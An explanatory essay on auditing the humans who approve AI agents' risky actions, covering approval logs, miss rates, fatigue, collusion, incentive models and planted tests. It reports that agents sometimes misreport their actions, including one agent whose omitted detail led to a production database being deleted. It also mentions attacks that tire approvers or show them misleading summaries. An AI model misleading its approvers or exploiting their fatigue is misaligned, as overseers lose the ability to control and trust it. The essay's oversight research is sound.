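# Auditing the Human Approvers of AI Agents

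## What an approver does and how one can fail

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions such as running commands, editing files, sending emails or moving money. Many organizations require a person, the approver, to consent before an agent takes its riskier actions. This arrangement, usually called a "human in the loop", is a common way to address the worry that an agent will do something harmful that nobody can undo. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the EU's AI Act mandates effective human oversight.

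How much human approval improves safety depends on the approvers. An approver may let a bad request through because they know too little about databases to judge a database command, or because they have already approved two hundred requests that day and stopped checking carefully. Auditing approvers means measuring how often each one lets bad requests through and finding out why.

### From proposal to execution

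Suppose a company's agent is cleaning up a database and proposes to delete a table of customer orders, which it takes for a duplicate. Software must first decide whether a person needs to review the deletion. As a baseline, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets the agent read data freely but requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. AWS recommends using fixed rules to sort the actions, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be deceived by it too.

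Deleting the table counts as high-risk, so the workflow pauses. The software saves the context (the agent's reasoning, the proposed action, the data behind it and the likely consequences) and notifies an approver, who reviews the request in an approval application. If the approver says yes, the application signals the workflow to continue and the agent deletes the table. If the approver says no, the application signals the workflow to stop. If nobody answers in time, the request passes to a second reviewer or a manager, or the software applies a safe default, typically blocking the action.

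What remains afterwards is the approval record. For this deletion, a good one would contain:

- who asked: the maintenance agent, working for a named analyst
- who approved, and under which login
- when the notification went out, when the approver opened the request, and when the answer came back
- what the approver saw on the screen, word for word
- the decision, any escalation to someone else, and the approver's stated reason
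- whether the deletion then ran

AWS's list covers the reviewer's identity, the notification and response times, the operation, the decision, escalations and the rationale. It omits the time the reviewer opened the request, which an auditor will need. A request answered forty minutes after the notification may have sat unread for thirty-nine of them.

Records have other gaps. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* documents what approvers see and what gets logged in the approval mode of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models. By default, the approver sees the function's name and arguments. For our deletion, those would be a command and a table name, with nothing to show whether the table really is a duplicate. The software supports five decisions: approve, modify, reject, escalate to the next approver, or terminate the run. A human at the terminal can only approve, reject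 or terminate by default, so a lack of edits there isn't evidence of carelessness. For agents that run their own tools, a logged approval means that the call had permission, but the call may never have run. Automatic approvals for those agents aren't logged.

### Maker and checker

Banks used this arrangement long before AI agents existed. Under maker-checker, one person (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) must release it. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citi, gives honest error as the first reason for it, since everyone eventually makes a mistake and a second person may spot it. Maker-checker is a form of separation of duties, also called segregation of duties or "four eyes". The Treasurer (2015), a magazine for corporate treasurers, defines this as the idea that no employee should be able both to commit and to conceal a fraud or an error. Under GAO's *Federal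 Internal Control Standards*, US government managers consider separating authority, custody and accounting. Roughly, the person who authorizes a payment should neither hold the money nor keep the books.

Computer scientists adopted the idea in the 1970s. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "separation of privilege" among their design principles, on a page that Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a security course. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this mattered for computers. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

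This protection depends on the two people failing independently. Say a maker gets 1 transaction in 100 wrong and a checker misses 1 error in 10. If their failures are independent, 1 transaction in 1,000 goes through with an error. If whatever fooled the maker also fools the checker, the rate stays close to 1 in 100 and the second signature adds almost no protection. The extreme case is collusion, where the two agree to defeat the check. GAO concedes that separation of duties "cannot absolutely prevent" managers from overriding controls, because employees may act together. In a control reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, the US standards institute NIST suggests rotating the people who give dual authorization, so that a corrupt pair has less time together.

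People who approve an AI agent's actions are even less independent than a bank's checker. The approver is often the same person who set the agent its task, a double role central to Mitchell and colleagues' argument. That person wants the job finished, whereas a bank's checker, at least on paper, has no stake in the payment. The approver also tends to learn about the action from the agent itself, and agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

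### Four rates

Measuring an approver takes four numbers. Call a request "bad" if a well-informed approver would refuse it, and take an invented approver who handles 1,000 requests:

| | Bad requests | Acceptable requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver says yes | 8 | 962 | 970 |
| Approver says no | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming requests that are bad, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The approval rate is the share of all requests that the approver approves, here 97%. The miss rate is the share of bad requests that the approver approves, 8 out of 20, or 40%. The false refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the approver refuses, 18 out of 980, or about 1.8%.

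Only the approval rate can be read straight off the log, and it is the least informative of the four. A perfect approver facing these requests would approve 98% of them. Someone who approved everything without looking would score 100%. So the 97% approval rate in records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can't by itself tell anyone whether the users were paying attention. The arithmetic behind this is

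approval rate = (base rate × miss rate) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false refusal rate)

which is one equation with one known quantity and three unknowns. A second approver could let through all 20 bad requests, refuse 30 good ones, and also arrive at exactly 97%.

It can be hard to decide which actions count as bad. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that reviewers who judged the riskiness of 125 agent actions reached moderate agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of an approver's "misses" may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the auditor, which makes any miss rate less certain.

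### Five failures and their traces

An approver might say yes to a bad request for at least five reasons. Each should leave a somewhat different mark in the record, though most of these marks are educated guesses. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the time to approval, the edit rate and the rejection rate, but states that thresholds on such indicators still need validation in the field.

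The first kind of failure is lack of skill, where the approver reads the request properly but can't judge it. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. They also collect evidence that skills fade when people rely on automation for a long time. One would expect an unskilled approver to have normal reading times, misses concentrated in one subject, and probably many false refusals or escalations, because a person who can't tell good requests from bad ones will err in both directions.

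An approver can also fail through inattention, when they could judge a request but don't bother. They open each request only briefly, however long or dangerous it is, and almost never edit or refuse one. Hsu and colleagues call this reflexive acceptance. But an expert handling routine requests from a good agent would produce much the same log, so this pattern justifies a closer look but doesn't prove inattention.

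Fatigue changes over the day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* imagines two guards, programs that pick out actions for human review. One sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is primed to keep clicking. The signs of fatigue in a log are reading time that shrinks and an approval rate that climbs as the number of requests rises, with a recovery after rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking approvals per hour and dwell time against it. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. People also use "approval fatigue" to mean habituation, a slower change in which users get used to the prompts and stop reading them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus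 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have named this as a core vulnerability. Habituation doesn't go away after a night's sleep, so comparing mornings with afternoons won't reveal it.

Approvers can also fail under pressure from managers who want output or requesters who want a yes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies have pushed engineers to produce more and more code with AI tools, often without proper oversight. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that some people "stop reviewing the code altogether". Approvals under pressure might cluster before deadlines or when the queue is long. Another plausible sign is a refused request that is approved when the same requester resends it unchanged. The best evidence may well be in emails and chat rather than in the approval record.

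The last failure is deliberate betrayal or a stolen account. An approver might pass false payments for a share of the money, as in some bank frauds, or an outsider might be using the approver's password. Betrayal may not change the averages, and may show only as an unusual concentration of approvals around one requester or payee. A stolen account might show up as approvals at unusual hours or from an unfamiliar device. Auditors can check the device only if the system logs it, and this is another field missing from AWS's list.

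Real cases can be hard to classify. On 26 February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind an online course platform, including two and a half years of students' submissions. Writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he says that earlier that evening he had noticed his coding agent creating far too many resources and stopped it. Later the agent said it would clean up the duplicates with a command that destroys everything on a certain list. That "looked logical" to him, since the same tool had created the duplicates, and he let it go ahead. He hadn't noticed that the agent had swapped in an older list, which included the live system. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later. The failure was partly inattention, and he says himself that he relied on the agent too much. But he had the skill and had caught an error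 that same night. The agent's announcement left out the one fact he needed, so a log of his decision would have shown a competent person agreeing to a sensible-sounding proposal.

### Careless and compromised approvers

Grigorev was careless at worst. A careless approver approves requests without examining them adequately, but doesn't want to let harm through. A compromised approver lets chosen requests through on purpose, or someone else controls their account or judgment. An approver who fails in any of the first four ways is careless in this broad sense, and one who fails in the fifth way is compromised.

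An organization has to look for different kinds of failure in different ways. Carelessness affects all of an approver's work, so a sample will reveal it. The organization can plant a harmless request with a known right answer and see whether the approver catches it. A careless approver with a 40% miss rate will fail about four in ten of these tests, assuming they resemble real requests.

A compromised approver may pass every one of these tests. In the table's example, an approver who catches 19 of the 20 bad requests and knowingly approves the twentieth for a friend has a miss rate of 5%, against 40% for the merely careless colleague. Ranking approvers by miss rate would therefore put the compromised one first. Re-review, a second and independent judgment of decisions already made, can in principle catch the twentieth request, but a random re-review of 50 decisions out of 1,000 has only a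 5% chance of including it. It is better to focus re-review on the highest-stakes actions and on pairs of people who appear together suspiciously often.

Outsiders can exploit an approver's carelessness, making it harder to distinguish from corruption. The Singapore Consensus describes work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks that would wear approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The approver in such a case has done nothing corrupt, but the attacker chooses which requests get through. Planted tests would still help, since they measure the carelessness that the attacker relies on.

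### Why testing the agent is not enough

Testing the agent thoroughly doesn't replace auditing its approver. Testing helps the organization estimate the base rate, meaning how often bad requests arrive, but the number of bad actions that go through is the base rate times the approver's miss rate. In the table, 2% times 40% gives 8 bad actions per 1,000 requests. Suppose a better agent halves the base rate to 1%, and the approver, who now hardly ever sees anything wrong, becomes less careful and misses 90% of bad requests. Then 9 bad actions per 1,000 requests go through. These figures are invented, but the concern is an old one, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" of 1983: the more the machine can do, the less prepared its human operator is to step in.

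Hsu and colleagues build this into how they classify agents. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. They class a deployment as T2 only if the approval log shows that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or refuse actions. If people accept actions reflexively, the deployment is classed as T3, even if the settings require approval for every action. Two banks could therefore run the same agent with the same configuration and be classed at different levels because their approvers behave differently.

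I think that is the right way round, though the difficulty then lies in interpreting the log. Hsu and colleagues leave open which patterns in a log show careful review, and whether people who do well on tests of complacency also respond well to unusual cases in real work.

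## Models of incentives, collusion and fatigue among checkers

Careful review and inattention often look the same in an approval log, as described in the previous section. Economists have studied the same problem with guards and inspectors, and have worked out when pay can motivate them to check even though nobody sees them do it. Their models treat laziness and bribery as choices. More recent simulations of AI oversight add fatigue, which an approver doesn't choose.

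### Counting the till

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) starts with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her whether the cash matches the bills. She is too busy to count it herself, so she has to take his word.

Suppose Ann hires Bob to count the till each night and report whether it matches the sales record. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count, since he earns the same if he guesses. If she adds a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without opening the till. A bonus for reporting that everything matches fails in the same way. Most approvers are paid something like a flat wage, and if their manager also praises people who keep the queue moving, the praise works like a bonus for approving.

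Rahman's remedy is for Ann to sometimes secretly take money out of the till. If she took some, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch. If she took nothing, she pays him only if he reports a match. Bob can no longer tell which answer will get him paid unless he counts. Rahman's examples of similar existing practices include mystery shoppers and covert tests of airport screeners.

The size of the wage still matters. Suppose Ann takes money one night in ten. Bob could say "it matches" every night without looking and still collect his wage nine times out of ten. Counting raises his average pay by only a tenth of the nightly wage, so that wage has to be at least ten times what avoiding the count is worth to him. Paying more for the rarer answer, as in Rahman's formal model, would be cheaper.

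### Robinson and Friday

In that model, an owner employs a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Working costs Friday a dollar's worth of effort, and monitoring costs Robinson the same, so each is a dollar better off if he rests. If Robinson monitors, he learns for certain whether Friday worked; otherwise he learns nothing.

The owner can't have Friday work every day, because Robinson would then know the right answer in advance and stop looking, and Friday would stop working. This is the worry from the previous section about an agent that hardly ever errs. So the owner tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk with probability 1 − μ, without telling Robinson which. To save effort, the owner also asks Robinson to monitor only some of the time, with probability σ. On days when Robinson is asked to monitor, the owner pays as follows, and on other days nobody is paid.

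| Friday's secret instruction | Robinson reports "worked" | Robinson reports "shirked" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Robinson gets 1/μ, Friday gets 1/σ | Nobody gets anything |
| Shirk | Nobody gets anything | Robinson gets 1/(1 − μ) |

Say the owner tells Friday to work nine times in ten, so μ = 0.9. Robinson then earns $1.11 for correctly reporting work and $10 for correctly reporting shirking. If he monitors, he always gives the right report, and on average he earns

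μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 1 + 1 = 2.

If he rests, he keeps his dollar of effort but has to guess. Always reporting "worked" gives him 1 + μ × 1/μ = 2, and always reporting "shirked" gives him 1 + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 2. Resting therefore never pays more than monitoring, and the owner can cheaply break the tie by raising both payments. If they are 10% higher, monitoring is worth $2.20 and resting $2.10. Friday's pay is set in the same way. He gets 1/σ with probability σ, which on average just covers his dollar of effort.

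The rarer the secret instruction to shirk, the larger the prize for spotting it must be. If Friday is told to shirk one day in a thousand, Robinson needs a prize of $1,000 to justify a dollar's worth of effort. Rahman concedes that real payments have limits, and a limit on the prize means that tests can't be too rare. If an organization can make a right answer worth at most 50 times the effort of a check, at least one case in 50 has to be a test. Tests also reduce output, because Friday produces nothing on the days he shirks. To avoid this loss, Rahman suggests having Friday do something harmless instead, such as changing the color of his socks. A harmless planted request serves the same purpose in an approval queue.

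Robinson faces only shirking that the owner arranged, because Friday does as the owner tells him. Approvers also meet bad requests that nobody planted. Under Ann's deal, Bob would lose his wage for honestly reporting a waiter's theft on a night when Ann took nothing. An organization that copies the scheme should therefore score approvers only on requests whose right answer it already knows. Some of those requests should be acceptable, because otherwise an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

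Robinson might also look for a shortcut to get paid for less effort. If the shortcut changes his reports in any situation, the owner can arrange that situation and withhold his pay. If it never changes them, whatever Friday does, it catches the same shirking as proper monitoring, and the owner has no reason to object. This is roughly how Rahman avoids needing an endless series of monitors for monitors. By the same reasoning, an approver who skims but refuses every request that a careful reader would refuse is doing the job, even if the reading times are short. But a shortcut that fails only on, say, misdirected payments will go unnoticed until somebody plants one as a test.

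The economists Alchian and Demsetz had earlier proposed making the monitor the owner, so that he profits from good work. Rahman replies that if Robinson, the monitor, owned the firm, he would have to pay Friday's wage himself after Friday had already done the work. Robinson would then never confirm that Friday had earned it, at least if the two weren't going to meet again. A stake in the business can thus give a checker a reason to misreport.

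### If Friday talks

The scheme depends on Friday keeping his instruction secret from Robinson. If Friday reveals it, Robinson can rest, give the right report every time and make $3 instead of $2. Friday gains too, because on a day when he is supposed to work he can rest and still collect his pay, making $2 instead of $1. Rahman calls this failure to withstand collusion "a notable weakness" of his contracts.

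Rahman offers partial defenses. Friday's tip is only talk, and if Robinson ignores it, Friday gains nothing by giving it. Rahman also constructs a different payment table under which Friday does just as well by lying to Robinson, so a free tip is worthless. But Robinson could still buy the information. Rahman thinks a second worker would make a collusion-proof contract possible.

Approvers can learn about a planted test from someone other than the requester. An approver who recognizes one can warn the whole team within minutes, and the person who plants the tests can tip off a friend. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, considers Rahman's method well suited to repeated checks if the organization can easily fake violations, can commit itself to the promised payments, and doesn't collude with the people under test. The last condition is a reason not to let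 anyone who submits requests plant the tests.

### A chain of monitors

An organization that distrusts its approvers may add a second layer to check them, and a third to check the second. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) works out when this fails.

Someone may or may not commit a crime. Monitor 1 can investigate at a cost c. If there was a crime, an investigation uncovers it with probability λ. If he doesn't investigate, he finds nothing. Monitor 1 then either accuses the suspect, with or without proof, or announces that he found nothing, which ends the game. Any accusation brings in Monitor 2, who can investigate whether Monitor 1 had proof and can accuse him of inventing the accusation. That second accusation brings in Monitor 3, and so on without end. A monitor who makes an accusation receives a reward, R, and the person he accuses pays a fine, P.

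Neighbors in the chain can make deals. Suppose Monitor 2 discovers that Monitor 1 lied, the reward for exposing him is $6,000 and the fine is $10,000. Monitor 1 would pay up to $10,000 for silence and Monitor 2 would take anything above $6,000, so a bribe of $8,000 leaves both better off. The reward must therefore be at least as large as the fine. It must also make up for the risk that the next monitor will falsely accuse an honest one. For the monitor at position n, the condition for no collusion is

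Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αₙ₊₁ × Pₙ

where αₙ₊₁ is the probability of a false accusation by the next monitor.

Rewards this large create the opposite temptation, to accuse people without investigating. To remove it, the fine a lying monitor can expect to pay must be at least as large as his reward. A liar may escape, because the next monitor doesn't always investigate and investigations don't always succeed, so the fine itself must be larger than the reward. The no-collusion condition requires the next monitor's reward to be at least as large as that fine. Each reward must therefore exceed the one before it, and Strulovici shows that it does so by at least a fixed percentage.

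This leads to the theorem that if investigations can fail (λ is below 1) and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor at any level investigates and reports truthfully in any equilibrium without collusion. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behavior.

The required growth can be very slow. With an investigation cost of $100, a ceiling of $10,000 and λ = 0.8, Strulovici's formula gives a minimum of about 0.2% per link, so rewards starting at $100 could take some 2,300 links to reach the ceiling. No company has that many layers of audit, but a short chain has a more immediate problem, which is that nobody checks the last monitor. He has no reason to pay for an investigation, so his announcement reveals nothing about the monitor before him. That monitor then has no reason to investigate either, and the same holds for each earlier monitor, back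 to the first.

This basic version fits approvers imperfectly because a monitor who reports finding nothing faces no further check, as if refusals were re-reviewed but approvals never were. Strulovici therefore sketches a version in which every monitor is checked, whatever he reports. The result still holds if the probability of catching a monitor who made up an accusation plus the probability of catching one who was lazy or hid evidence is less than 1. If re-reviewers catch more than half of each, the proof no longer applies. That doesn't guarantee honest checking, but it suggests that a few very good re-reviewers may help more than another layer of mediocre ones.

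### Honest people and lasting evidence

The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that monitors have no ethical motives, so they care about money and effort but not about the truth. The second is that neighboring monitors can pay each other.

Having even one honest checker helps a great deal, because its results can be used to discipline the others. Strulovici's earlier paper gives the example of an athlete's two blood samples, each tested by a different laboratory. If everyone believes the second laboratory is honest, the sports authority can punish the first whenever their results differ, so the first will test carefully even if it cares only about money.

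This depends on the second laboratory's reputation as well as its honesty. If it is honest but everyone thinks it is corrupt, nobody will believe its result or use it to reward or punish the first laboratory, and testing may fail just as if both were corrupt. An organization that re-reviews approvals would do well to choose people whom the approvers believe cannot be bribed.

The earlier paper also shows that when checkers don't pay each other, even entirely selfish ones can report truthfully, provided the evidence is still there for the next person to examine. Anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, for example, however many people have read it. The organization can pay each checker when later findings agree with theirs and penalize them otherwise, with larger payments and penalties for more surprising reports.

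Checking one laboratory against the next doesn't work with blood samples, because each test uses up some of the evidence, which Strulovici calls "information attrition". The laboratory with the last sample can report anything without fear of contradiction, so it has no reason to run the test, and the first laboratory then has no honest result to be compared with. In the model, no laboratory has a reason to run the test even if there are 1,000 samples to begin with, since each one thinks ahead to when the samples run out. Real inspectors probably don't think 1,000 steps ahead, so I would give more weight to the two-sample case.

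Approvals of destructive actions resemble the blood test. Once an agent has deleted the table of customer orders from the previous section, a re-reviewer can't check whether it was a duplicate. Keeping a copy of the table and of the screen the approver saw would let others repeat the check.

### Guards in a circle

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) suggested arranging the chain of guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, Guard 2 watches Guard 1, and Guard 3 watches Guard 2. Guard 1 also watches Guard 3, so three guards are enough for every guard to be watched.

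Hurwicz added the condition that watching must make the watched person truthful. That assumes away most of the difficulty, and he gave no formal analysis of the circle of guards. Strulovici objects that the circle invites collusion because each guard has some indirect control over his own guard. If Guard 1 goes easy on Guard 3, Guard 3 can go easy on Guard 2, who can go easy on Guard 1. Three engineers who approve the actions of one another's agents could begin colluding this way without discussing it.

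Hurwicz had two other answers, which I find more convincing. One was that some guardians, whom he called "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption, though he thought they were rare. The other was to rely on outsiders who have a selfish reason to stop corruption. He described an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs, like the payments between neighbors in Strulovici's chain. Senior judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation, which helped their careers and protected them from blame. For approvers, the nearest equivalent might be an audit team that reports to someone outside the approvers' department and gets credit for what it finds.

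He also noted that a few guards could each watch many people, which would avoid the need for an infinite number of guards, but that they might run out of capacity.

### A reviewer who tires

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026, Emre Turan puts such a limit into a formula. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

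where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per request, to 50% at a load of 50 and to its floor of 20% at a load of 65. From then on, four out of five dangerous actions get through.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A guard program gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one tires the reviewer, who then misses them. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, whereas escalating everything let through 57%.

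The simulation had no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says the result follows directly from it. A rough calculation supports this. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the formula alone would let through about 52% of them under full escalation. Turan also chose hard cases on purpose, and 83 of the 125 actions count as dangerous, a far higher share than most approvers would see. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh and never recovers with rest, so 25 could mean 25 a day or 25 a week.

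It is still plausible that harmless requests wear reviewers out. Whether real approvers have a point beyond which more escalation makes things worse, and where it lies, depends on a curve that somebody would have to measure. Turan's model also shows a limit of Rahman's approach. Robinson rests because he is better off resting, so a better contract can change his behavior, but Turan's reviewer misses things because of the load, and the formula has no term for a bonus. Both incentives and load presumably affect real reviewers.

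The same paper's agreement figure, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, should be read with similar caution. The three "reviewers" were a language model playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict-compliance persona, and human approvers might agree more or less. The cautious and strict personas agreed fairly well (pairwise kappa 0.71), but the pragmatic one agreed less with them (0.42 and 0.47). The pragmatic persona labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labeled 45 safe, so most of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. If human approvers differ for the same reason, an organization could reduce the disagreement by writing down how much risk it will tolerate, which would also give its auditors a firmer basis for calling a decision a miss.

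### Assuming a good reviewer

Other work on AI agents treats the reviewer's skill as a fixed number. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ask how much of an agent's work people must review for the combined system to reach a given reliability. They ran 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed soon after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its answer. Answers above a threshold count as accepted, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole is then

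(share accepted × agent's success rate on those) + (share reviewed × reviewer's success rate).

They measured the first part. For the second, they assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly, however many cases they get. The other 10% includes errors in both directions, not only misses.

Chatrath and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the reviewer's assumed success rate by repeating the analysis with other values, across 31 reliability targets for each agent. When they lowered the rate from 90% to 80% and left the agents unchanged, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%. The highest target that any agent could meet while still handling some cases alone was 77.5%. In 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target, every case went to a human.

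Fatigue would make this worse. In these figures, a less reliable reviewer has to review more cases. If reviewing more cases also makes the reviewer less reliable, as in Turan's model, the two effects reinforce each other, and an organization that responds to a poor approver by sending them more requests may make them even less reliable. Assuming a constant success rate leaves out this loop. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may vary with the policy, because the cases that reach a reviewer tend to be hard, and they recommend measuring reviewers directly in future.

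They also calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which each chosen policy would still meet its target. For a target of 76%, that rate is 69.0% with Claude Opus 5 and 89.0% with GPT-5.6-Luna. If reviewers turned out to be right 85% of the time, only the policy with Claude Opus 5 would meet the target.

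## Estimating one approver's error rate from the records

Chatrath and colleagues had to assume a success rate for their reviewers. Even with a year of approval records, an organization usually can't calculate one from the log alone, because the log doesn't show which requests were bad. It then has to re-review many old decisions or plant many tests.

### Two approvers with the same approval rate

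Write b for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false refusal rate. The earlier formula for the approval rate then amounts to everything the approver doesn't refuse:

approval rate = 1 − [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose 1 request in 200 is bad, so b = 0.5%. Two invented approvers, Maya and Tom, each handle 10,000 requests, 50 of them bad.

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 90% |
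| False refusal rate | 0.1% | 0.45% |
| Bad requests refused | 40 | 5 |
| Acceptable requests refused | 10 | 45 |
| Bad requests approved | 10 | 45 |
| Approval rate | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Tom approves more than four times as many bad requests as Maya, yet their approval rates are the same to the first decimal place. When 0.5% of requests are bad, an approval rate of 99.5% is consistent with any miss rate from 0 to 100%.

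The approval rate is more useful if the organization knows that bad requests are common. If 2% of requests were bad and Tom refused only 0.5%, he would be approving at least three quarters of the bad ones, even if every refusal were correct. A high approval rate can therefore show that an approver misses a large share of bad requests, but it can't show that the share is small.

A quick next step is to have an expert re-review the refusals, since each approver has only about 50. The expert would find that 40 of Maya's refusals and 5 of Tom's were justified. If both approvers received the same mix of requests, Maya catches eight times as many bad requests as Tom.

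That still doesn't give Maya's miss rate, because 40 catches could be 40 out of 50 or 40 out of 400. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) works out the limits for a similar problem, in which AI agents pick out items for an expensive human assessor and nobody judges the rest. The assessor's verdicts show how many of the picked items were good, but put almost no limit on how many good items the agents overlooked. In Maya's case, the same arithmetic allows a miss rate anywhere between 0 and 99.6%. The paper shows that, without assumptions about the agents, the only way to narrow the range is to judge some of the items they did not pick, which correspond to an approver's approvals.

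### Skill and strictness

Two approvers with the same skill can have different miss rates because one is stricter. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people spot faint signals, separates skill from strictness.

In a simple model, each request gives the approver an impression of how suspicious it is, measured on a scale. Acceptable requests vary around an average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Bad requests vary by the same amount around a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the approver's sensitivity, written d′. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same definition. The approver refuses any request that looks more suspicious than a cutoff, called the criterion or decision threshold. The table shows three approvers who all have a d′ of 3.

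| Cutoff | False refusal rate | Miss rate | Cost ratio that makes this cutoff the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 199 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 10 |
| 3.5 | 0.02% | 69% | 0.5 |

The last column is the cost of letting a bad request through divided by the cost of refusing an acceptable one, with a base rate of 0.5%. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, the best cutoff depends on how common bad cases are, how sensitive the person is and what each kind of error costs. An approver should refuse a request when the impression it gives is at least

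(1 − b)/b × (cost of a needless refusal)/(cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a bad request as from an acceptable one. So an approver who misses 31% of bad requests may be doing exactly what the organization rewards, if it treats a bad action as only ten times worse than a delay. An approver who misses 69% is acting as if a needless refusal were twice as bad as a deleted database.

The remedy depends on which of the two is wrong. Maya's rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.9 and Tom's to about 1.3. If Tom's manager told him to be strict enough to match Maya's 20% miss rate, he would have to refuse about 31% of acceptable requests. He needs training or better information instead. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, distinguishes whether a person can notice the warning signs from whether the signs are available to notice.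 A low d′ may therefore result from an approval screen that doesn't show them.

Overall accuracy hides these differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for examining the threshold separately, because people who perform equally well with AI assistance can use quite different decision strategies.

### Re-reviewing approvals

The most direct way to learn the miss rate is to have an expert judge a random sample of approvals. Suppose the expert reviews 200 approvals from each person. Maya approved 10 bad requests out of about 9,950, so her sample will contain 0.2 bad requests on average. Tom's sample will contain 0.9 on average. The expert has an 82% chance of finding no bad requests in Maya's sample and a 40% chance of finding none in Tom's, so a clean sample is weak evidence that an approver is careful.

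With 2,000 approvals each, the averages rise to 2 bad approvals for Maya and 9 for Tom. If the organization treated five or more as a sign of trouble, it would be wrong about each of them roughly 5% of the time. Reviewing that many approvals at five minutes per case would take an expert about 170 hours for each approver.

An auditor can review fewer approvals by sampling the types of request that are most often bad. Suppose deletions and payments make up a tenth of the requests but contain 80% of the bad ones, so their base rate is 4%. A sample of 200 approvals from that group would contain 1.7 bad ones for Maya and 7.3 for Tom, assuming their error rates are the same there. The result applies only to deletions and payments, so the organization still needs a smaller sample of everything else.

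Published sample sizes can make this look easier than it is. In a worked example, Chang and Zhang find that judging 192 of 800 unselected papers is enough to estimate the share of good papers the agents missed, to within 5 percentage points of the whole collection. That margin is too wide for Maya and Tom's case, where it is ten times the base rate.

The expert makes mistakes too. If the expert wrongly rejects 1 acceptable request in 100, a sample of 200 will produce about two false "misses", more than the number of real ones in either sample. A second expert should therefore review every apparent miss before anyone counts it. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations of medical tests to show how treating an imperfect judge as perfect distorts the results. The simulations included a laboratory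 culture that detected only 65% of infections. When the analysis assumed the culture never erred, other tests that correctly cleared 90% of healthy people appeared 10 to 20 percentage points worse than they were, because some of the infections they had rightly detected counted as false alarms.

### Planted tests

Planted tests avoid the shortage of bad requests, since the organization can make as many as it wants. It can learn more about Tom's miss rate from 30 tests than from 200 re-reviewed approvals. Tom would miss about 27 of the 30, and Maya about 6.

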